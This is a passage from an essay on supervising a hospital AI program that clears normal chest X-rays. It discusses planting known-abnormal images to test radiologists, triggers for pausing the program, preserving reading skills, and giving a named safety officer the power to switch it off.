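In the last stage, a radiologist checks about eight cleared X-rays a week, and nearly all will be normal. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in simulated luggage missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. The hospital could therefore add two old X-rays with known problems each week and tell the radiologist after each one whether she found the problem.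 Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto their X-rays. Wolfe's team later found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, which is some evidence that planting cases could help. After a year, the hospital would have about 100 results showing how often its radiologists catch known problems. These would also be its best evidence if an inspector asked whether its oversight was effective.

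**Triggers for withdrawal.** Sampling finds large faults slowly. If a scanner repair made the program miss something serious in 5% of the X-rays it cleared, the hospital would need more than seven weeks to be 95% sure of finding at least one case, even with perfect checkers. By then the program would have made about 30 such errors. Counting the X-rays it clears would often reveal a problem sooner. If it normally clears about 80 a week and suddenly clears 150, the hospital should pause it that day and find out why.

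The hospital should also pause the program after any serious miss that a radiologist would have caught, and return to the silent trial after a major update. A program that adds one serious miss in 20,000 would make one about every five years, so pausing each time would cause little disruption. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the hospital should write these triggers down before it starts. The 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting, because a regulator had to choose a threshold after a crash, with hundreds of aircraft already in service.

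**Keeping the skill.** If the hospital withdraws the program, radiologists will have to read about 80 more X-rays a week, which takes two hours. The hospital can easily keep that much time in reserve. If the program cleared 60% of X-rays instead of 8.5%, the extra reading would take more than 14 hours a week, and the hospital might no longer employ anyone to do it. Trainees also learn what disease looks like partly by seeing many healthy chests, so the hospital could have them read some cleared X-rays before showing them the program's result. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether AI makes doctors lose skill, so the harm is not firmly established, but this precaution takes little effort.

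One named radiologist should decide whether the program moves to the next stage, review each miss and answer patients who ask why nobody looked at their X-ray. England's National Health Service already requires its organisations to name a clinical safety officer for health software. There is little evidence that naming someone prevents errors, and if she has no real control, she becomes the scapegoat Green warns about. She therefore needs the authority to switch the program off without asking the manager whose budget depends on it. She also needs colleagues with two hours a week to spare, so that switching off a faulty program doesn't leave a backlog of unread X-rays.
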